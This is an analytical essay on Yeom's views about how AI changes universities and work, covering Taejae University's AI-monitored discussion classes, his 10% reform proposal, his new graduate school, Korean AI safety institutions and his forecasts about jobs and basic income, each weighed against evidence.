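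He was less worried a year later. Financial News reported that when an interviewer asked in March 2026 whether AI would weaken students' memory and critical thinking, Yeom replied that this might look serious "from an old-fashioned perspective" but was not. He also called the adoption of AI irreversible. His most specific known remarks on deliberate misuse are still those in the 2023 interview.

Yeom is not known to have commented on loss of human control over AI, the 2024 Seoul summit, the Korean AI Safety Institute or international AI rules. He called AI "merely a tool" while speaking about cities. The phrase might suggest that he doubts an AI system could act against the wishes of the people in charge of it, but he probably did not have that question in mind.

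One of the two majors at his new graduate school touches on governance across borders, teaching students to design ways for governments, companies, local communities and international organisations to work together. According to the Electronic Times, the problems the major covers include the shift to AI, population change, the decline of rural regions and geopolitical conflict. This course description doesn't show what rules Yeom would want.

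The government's own safety work is easier to trace. In May 2024 South Korea and Britain hosted the AI Seoul Summit, the follow-up to a meeting on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. President Yoon presented it as a chance to widen the discussion (Yoon, 2024, *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*). In their declaration, the leaders put innovation and inclusion alongside safety.

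The AI Safety Institute opened that November inside a state-funded electronics research institute. It studies the risks of AI, develops ways to test for them and works with similar institutes abroad, but it is not a regulator. It began work more than a year before the AI Basic Act took effect, and Article 12 now gives it a legal basis.

Any position that the safety and trust subcommittee of Yeom's committee took would be better evidence of its members' views than of his. The government dealt with AI's national security risks separately. In March 2025 the National Security Office brought together officials from seven agencies to discuss threats from AI, according to the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *「National AI Security Consultative Group」 Launched* (2025). Wang Yunjong, a deputy national security adviser, chaired the meeting.

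## What does Yeom think AI changes about universities and work?

Yeom thinks AI makes memorised knowledge much less valuable, so universities should teach students to ask questions and solve problems instead. He also expects AI to weaken the system in which most adults live on a company salary. He made both arguments most fully in his March 2026 interview with Financial News. The newspaper mentioned that earlier that year he had published a book of his thoughts on education reform in the age of AI, but it did not give the title.

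### The argument for changing universities

Yeom argues that universities have no real choice about AI. He recalled that engineering schools in the 1970s debated whether to let students use calculators, and that people who wrote by hand and typed up the pages afterwards used to insist they could not think any other way. Both concerns now seem dated. He expects people to think with AI just as they now think while typing, and he borrowed the term "AI native" from Stanford for someone who uses AI as fluently as a first language. He said science and engineering students at top Seoul universities already often ask AI, not their professors, about their experiments.

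Most undergraduates learn from textbooks and then sit exams that test how much they have memorised, which Yeom thinks has little point now. Some subjects take only six months to learn, and anyone can choose courses from Stanford or Harvard on the online platform Coursera. He pointed out that the software company Palantir hires people straight from high school, and predicted that the system of four-year degrees would eventually break down. He said undergraduates should first learn to think logically and creatively, and specialise later.

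Palantir is weak evidence for a claim this broad. A famous technology company can choose from a very large pool of able teenagers, but a hospital still needs doctors with medical degrees. Degrees also help employers choose between applicants they know nothing about, and Coursera has offered courses for more than a decade without replacing degrees.

Yeom's views on skills have better support. *AI가 신입의 일을 가져간 자리* (2026), an article on AI and entry-level work from the Korean higher-education outlet SpotlightU, reported that employers want judgement, communication and problem-solving as well as the ability to use AI. But it also reported that the entry-level jobs most exposed to AI increasingly require the abilities of an experienced worker. This counts against the advice to specialise later, because a graduate with good general skills and no field might struggle to get a first job.

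His general position is not unusual in Korea. Choi Jae-boong, a professor at Sungkyunkwan University, told a conference in September 2026 that universities should rethink their curricula and stop trying to restrict students' use of AI (Nam, 2026, *Universities must rethink curricula instead of restricting students' use of AI*).

### Does relying on AI weaken thinking?

Yeom argues, mainly from his own experience, that AI will move people away from useless skills and towards "higher-order capabilities". As a student in the 1970s he knew about 100 telephone numbers by heart. Now he cannot remember two, but he does not believe that smartphones have made him less intelligent. He adds that nobody today would treat winning an abacus competition as a top-level skill.

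This is probably the weakest step in the argument. A phone's contact list replaces one narrow task, and people do not need to know telephone numbers to reason. A chatbot can write the essay or solve the problem that the student was supposed to learn from, so it can replace the higher-order work too. Yeom also learned to think long before he owned a smartphone, so we can infer little from his example about a student who has had AI from the start.

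Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this more directly in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, or with no AI. The students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam that everyone took without AI. The students who got hints did even better in practice, and about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI.

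The experiment covered school mathematics over a short period, with a model that is now old, so it cannot show what happens over a whole degree. But it is evidence against Yeom's unqualified claim that AI will not reduce human ability. The effect seems to depend on how students use AI, and many will ask a chatbot for the answer if left alone with it. Teaching by discussion might help because students have to explain and defend an idea, though in an online class they could read the explanation from another window.

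### The 10% proposal

Yeom compares elite American universities to aircraft carriers, too big to turn easily. He also blames incentives, saying that for 20 to 30 years professors and universities have been evaluated almost entirely on research, so professors concentrate on writing papers with graduate students and pay little attention to undergraduates.

Yeom therefore recommends that each university start an internal experiment that changes at least 10% of what it does. A university could give 10% of its undergraduates personalised instruction with AI support, and add online courses or periods of study in different countries. He accepts that this would take significant investment, but thinks even 5% would make a huge competitive difference.

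Starting small is sensible because a failed experiment does less damage and the other students provide a comparison. But at a university with 20,000 undergraduates, 10% is 2,000 students, or 100 groups of 20, far more than the 32 students Taejae started with. Yeom did not tell the interviewer how a university should choose the students or judge the results. If it took volunteers, they might well do better than other students anyway, and the university would learn little about the teaching.

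Large Korean universities may also be more willing to change than he suggests. In an August 2026 survey by the Korean Council for University Education (KCUE, 2026), reform of the curriculum and academic system ranked fourth among university presidents' concerns overall and third at large universities. Funding programmes run by national and local government came first at every type of university. This fits Yeom's point about incentives, as presidents will probably change teaching faster if they receive funding for it.

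The government has begun to do so. In September 2026 the science ministry launched 18 "AI-centred universities" and 15 graduate schools for applying AI in industry at 24 institutions, according to 박 (2026), in *[초지능 시대 인재양성] AI중심대학·AX대학원, 문제해결 중심 '교육 혁신' 주도한다*. A month later, 12 universities in the capital region met to discuss redesigning lectures and assessment now that students use AI every day, the Electronic Times reported. It is too early to know whether any of this will change what happens in the classroom.

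Moving courses online is the easy part, but a university that met its 10% mainly this way could make undergraduate teaching worse. Jung (2025), in *Top universities push online learning, raising questions about oversight*, reports that six large Seoul universities offered 534 online courses in the second semester of 2024, 321 of them at Yonsei University. Jung linked a series of mass cheating scandals to weak oversight of such courses and fierce competition for grades.

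### How Taejae teaches

Taejae is Yeom's attempt at the alternative. Legally it is a "cyber university", the Korean category for distance learning, but its students live together in dormitories. They take classes online, in English, in groups of 20 or fewer. As part of the course, they live in several countries. In each city, they research a local issue such as climate change, urban regeneration or business trends, according to Daum News' *Global cyber college Taejae University to open in September*.

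Taejae teaches online even though its students share a building. Yeom's reason is that an online class leaves a record for software to analyse, while a classroom lecture "is ephemeral; it disappears", as he told Financial News. Taejae tracks how long each student speaks and what they say, and uses AI to give individual feedback.

At a conference in Seoul in November 2026, Yeom said that his instruction to Taejae's professors is to stop teaching altogether and run the class as a discussion (Jhoo, 2026, *University leaders call for practical AI training, commercialization*). The software times the professors too, and checks for signs that students are showing skills such as critical thinking. In March, Yeom had said that Taejae students listen to lectures from professors around the world. Both statements can be true if students get the lectures before class, which is how Taejae describes its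 new graduate school.

Speaking time is easy to measure but a poor guide to learning, because some students talk a lot without thinking hard and some quiet ones follow everything. Students who know the software is timing them may also talk more just to improve their figures. Critical thinking is a better measure, but much harder for software to recognise. A useful test would be to compare the software's ratings with those of experienced teachers who watch the same class, but Yeom gave no figures on this.

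About 410 people applied for the first class in 2023, and Taejae admitted 32. It had places for 100 students from abroad but took five of the 37 who applied, according to Daum News' *Taejae University to take its inaugural class to Tokyo, New York*. Two were from Vietnam and the others from Tunisia, Kazakhstan and Israel. The head of admissions said the university wanted to be selective. Everyone admitted got a three-year scholarship.

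The plan was for students to spend three semesters in Seoul, then one each in Tokyo, New York, Hong Kong and Moscow, and the last one back in Seoul. The Moscow semester may since have been dropped. It was planned for the fourth year, and Jhoo reported that students now return to Korea in their fourth year for a final project.

On an eight-semester timetable, the first class will finish in the summer of 2027, so the model can't yet be judged by its graduates' careers. Even good results would be hard to interpret at first, because the class is tiny and students who got through such a selective process would probably have done well at an ordinary university.

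Taejae's model would also be expensive to copy. It opened with three academic staff for every student, about 100 in total, of whom 60 were part-time. The founder's 300 billion won, which Yeom expected to last ten years, works out at 30 billion a year. Even if Taejae filled 200 places in each of its four year groups, that would be 37.5 million won per student per year. Taejae has so far relied on a rich donor, though AI feedback might eventually make small-group teaching cheaper.

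### The AI and Future Strategy graduate school

In July 2026 Yeom announced a graduate school for people who already have a field of their own, including those in work. He told the Electronic Times that he had founded it because working people need retraining for AI, and that universities should do more than award degrees. It has two majors:

- **AI Convergence Strategy** trains people to plan how an industry or organisation should adopt AI. It starts with two tracks, one for finance and one for culture, the arts and media content, and the school intends to add others such as law and education.
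- **Future Governance Strategy**, the major on governance across borders, aims to produce plans that people can carry out, which Yeom's university presents as the difference from an ordinary public-policy school.

The school calls its approach to the first major "X+AI", where X is the student's own field. Students start with a problem from their own work, then ask whether AI can help. Many organisations do the reverse, buying a tool and then looking for a use for it. Yap Peng Tan, the provost of VinUniversity in Hanoi, argued similarly on the November panel that the real shortage is of people who combine knowledge of a field with practical AI skills.

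This is in slight tension with Yeom's plan for undergraduates, who are supposed to leave specialising until later, because the graduate school depends on students having already specialised. People with ten years in a bank have done that, but a new Taejae graduate might not have much of an X to bring.

The school's opening date is unclear. In July the Electronic Times reported that the school would launch that September. In October the newspaper reported that applications were open from 6 October to 6 November for master's students who would start in March 2027. The school may have opened formally in September and be taking its first students in March, or the March group may be its second.

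### What happens to work

Yeom told the Electronic Times that AI is reorganising the whole system of mass production. Robots, which he calls "physical AI", will take over production. Office work grew during the twentieth century because someone had to manage mass production, and AI will take over that work too.

His most specific forecast, made earlier at the May 2024 business forum, is also the least convincing. He said that 85% of the jobs in 2030 would be ones that did not exist in the twentieth century, according to Choi, who gave no source for the figure. It resembles a much-repeated claim from a 2017 report by Dell Technologies and the Institute for the Future, which was based on estimates by experts at a workshop. Teachers, nurses, cooks, drivers, builders and shop workers all existed well before 2000. It is very hard to see how such jobs could shrink to 15% of the total by 2030, unless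 every job that now involves new tools counts as a new job.

The main objection to the broader forecast is about speed. According to Jhoo, Tan cited reports that 95% of organisations could not yet measure any economic gain from their spending on AI. Tan added that productivity took about 60 years to rise noticeably after the steam engine, about 40 after electricity and about 25 after the internet, while the public has had AI for about four. AI could well spread faster than steam engines did, and slow gains so far do not show that Yeom is wrong about the direction of change. But in 2026 he gave no dates for his forecast, and a change over 40 years would call for quite different policies from a change over five.

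AI may already be reducing the number of jobs for young Koreans. SpotlightU reported that 94% of the fall in youth jobs in Korea was in sectors highly exposed to AI. This is consistent with AI taking over junior office work, though those sectors could have cut jobs for other reasons.

Yeom is fairly optimistic about these changes because he thinks salaried work is historically unusual. People have lived on company salaries for only about 100 years, he told Financial News, and before that families grew crops and raised animals for themselves. Now people see failing to get a job as a disaster. He expects individuals to start their own ventures and create new works once machines do the tasks that turned people into "machine parts".

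Salaries could last even though they are a recent custom. Yeom also said, in the same answer, that many people starved to death in the eighteenth century, so life before salaries gives little reason to expect life after them to be good. A salary protects people from risk because the company usually has to pay it even in a bad month. People who live from their own ventures carry that risk themselves, and many new ventures fail.

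In response to this, Yeom said only that universal basic income might come, and that people would then no longer fear hunger or homelessness. Such a scheme pays everyone regularly, whether or not they work, and would be difficult to fund. South Korea has about 52 million people, so even 1 million won a month each would cost around 620 trillion won a year. In 2024, the science ministry and Bain & Company estimated that bringing AI into the whole economy would produce a yearly gain of half that amount.

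A basic income would also need a strong state to collect the taxes and make the payments, which is hard to reconcile with Yeom's prediction that governments will shrink while companies set more of the social agenda. Even if he means that governments will do little besides hand out money, running a programme of this size would still take a substantial government.

Companies also answer to their owners, and voters cannot remove a chief executive whose agenda they dislike. This lack of public control matters more if Yeom is right that the "top 1%" of talent may create the new systems everyone else lives with.
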